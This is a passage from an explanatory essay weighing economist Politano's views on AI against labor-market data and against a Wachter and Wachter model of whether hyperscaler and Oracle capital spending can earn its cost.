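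Unemployment was 4.4% in February 2026 and 4.3% in March. Klein compares this with 4.4% in March 2020, which makes the recent rate look better because pandemic layoffs had already begun that month. The rate was about 3.6% when ChatGPT came out, so Politano could no longer say that it had stayed the same. But it had risen only about 0.7 points in more than three years and was still far below 10%, and the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise. A study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, found that unemployment had risen less in the occupations most exposed to AI. Average hourly pay also rose 3.8% in the year to February, according to TechRepublic's *Tech Employment Falls Again as US Economy Loses 92,000 Jobs*.

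In July 2026 the economist Jed Kolko gave much the same assessment in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. He said AI was plainly visible in statistics on investment, trade and share prices, but not in the broad data on employment.

Companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs. Jack Dorsey's Block cut about 4,000 people in February 2026, nearly half its staff. Klein lists Block, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft among the firms that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs or buyouts. He suspects that some hired too many people earlier and are now telling investors what they most want to hear. That is close to Politano's account of the Techcession, and job postings provide some support for it. Brookings describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT could have caused it.

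The evidence of some damage to jobs is stronger for office workers, especially young ones. Finance, information, and professional and business services have together been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output kept growing, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), which attributes the losses to a mix of earlier overhiring, streamlining and automation. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026. The Stanford institute SIEPR says AI may be part of the reason, and that human resources executives see its effects more in jobs they never fill than in layoffs. Layoff counts don't capture a company's decision to stop recruiting graduates.

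So far, the data fit Politano's view better than that of the people who expected mass unemployment. But Amodei's five-year period hasn't ended, and what AI has already done can't disprove a forecast about what it will be able to do. Politano's prediction in the video had no end date, which makes it harder to test than theirs.

### Whether the investment will earn its cost

Politano has mostly described the bet behind AI spending without predicting who will win it. In 2024 he wrote that AI developers were each counting on better products and more customers to justify the spending. By early 2026 he was calling the spending a gamble. Revenue growth was not speeding up much at most tech companies, and investment was growing much faster than revenue.

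Politano set two conditions for the spending to speed up American growth. AI has to make its users more productive, and the companies that supply the computing have to earn enough from it to cover the expense. AI can meet the first condition without meeting the second. If several companies offer equally good models, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit. He also worried about individual companies. Even if the technology succeeds, he wrote, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic could lose badly if customers move en masse to a competitor's better model.

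When he wrote, there was little sign that AI had made its users more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Adoption was also growing slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that the share of American businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026.

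Politano gave two reasons why the boom could continue anyway. New models could somewhat reliably complete software tasks that would take a person six hours, and the length of task they could handle was doubling about every seven months. Most AI companies also had large profits from other businesses and could easily raise more money from investors. Ample funding can keep the spending going for a long time without a payoff, but it doesn't show that the spending will pay off.

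Wachter and Wachter try to work out how much the companies must expect to earn. They put the combined capital expenditure of Oracle and Politano's four hyperscalers at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match.

Their method is to assume that the companies know what they are doing and then reason backward from the spending. A company should keep adding capital until the last dollar's worth is expected to bring in just enough each year to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. If one leaves out the chance of later breakthroughs, the best amount of capital in their model is

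K = z × [α / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

where z is productivity, α is capital's share of output, r is the required return and δ is the depreciation rate. Capital is proportional to productivity, so if productivity suddenly triples, companies should want three times as much capital. The other terms cancel when one compares capital before and after the jump, which means that Wachter and Wachter can estimate its size without knowing what return investors demand. To justify the investment they project through 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

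Spending in 2026 exceeds the 2022 level by $600 billion. On a rough calculation, if the equipment loses 20% of its value each year and investors want a 10% return, that extra spending would have to bring in about $180 billion a year at first, after running costs. Spending in other years would need its own return on top of that.

The 2.7-fold jump alone would add 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance per year over two years, which raises the top of their range to 58 points. They compare this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 points in ten years, which would mean the companies are making an enormous mistake.

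The model can't rule that out, because it assumes the companies have good judgment. It also treats the AI sector as a single investor, which leaves out Politano's worry about losers. Five companies might each spend heavily because falling behind seems worse than overspending, and together they could build far more than all their customers will pay for.

The contracts that Wachter and Wachter collected are some evidence of real demand since Politano's article. Alphabet has agreed to supply AI chips on a very large scale, with most of the revenue due in 2027. Amazon's projected spending is based partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's AI chips. But both companies are AI developers, so Amazon's return depends on whether they can earn enough from their own customers.

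Politano's claim about ample funding fits his four hyperscalers much better than it fits Oracle, which he left out of his total. Oracle expects revenue of $90 billion in fiscal 2027, up from $67 billion the year before. Wachter and Wachter estimate that its capital expenditure in 2027 will be $105 billion, more than its revenue. In February 2026, Oracle announced a $50 billion financing program to help fund the expansion.

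Neither the Big Think video nor his two long articles on the boom discuss AI safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.
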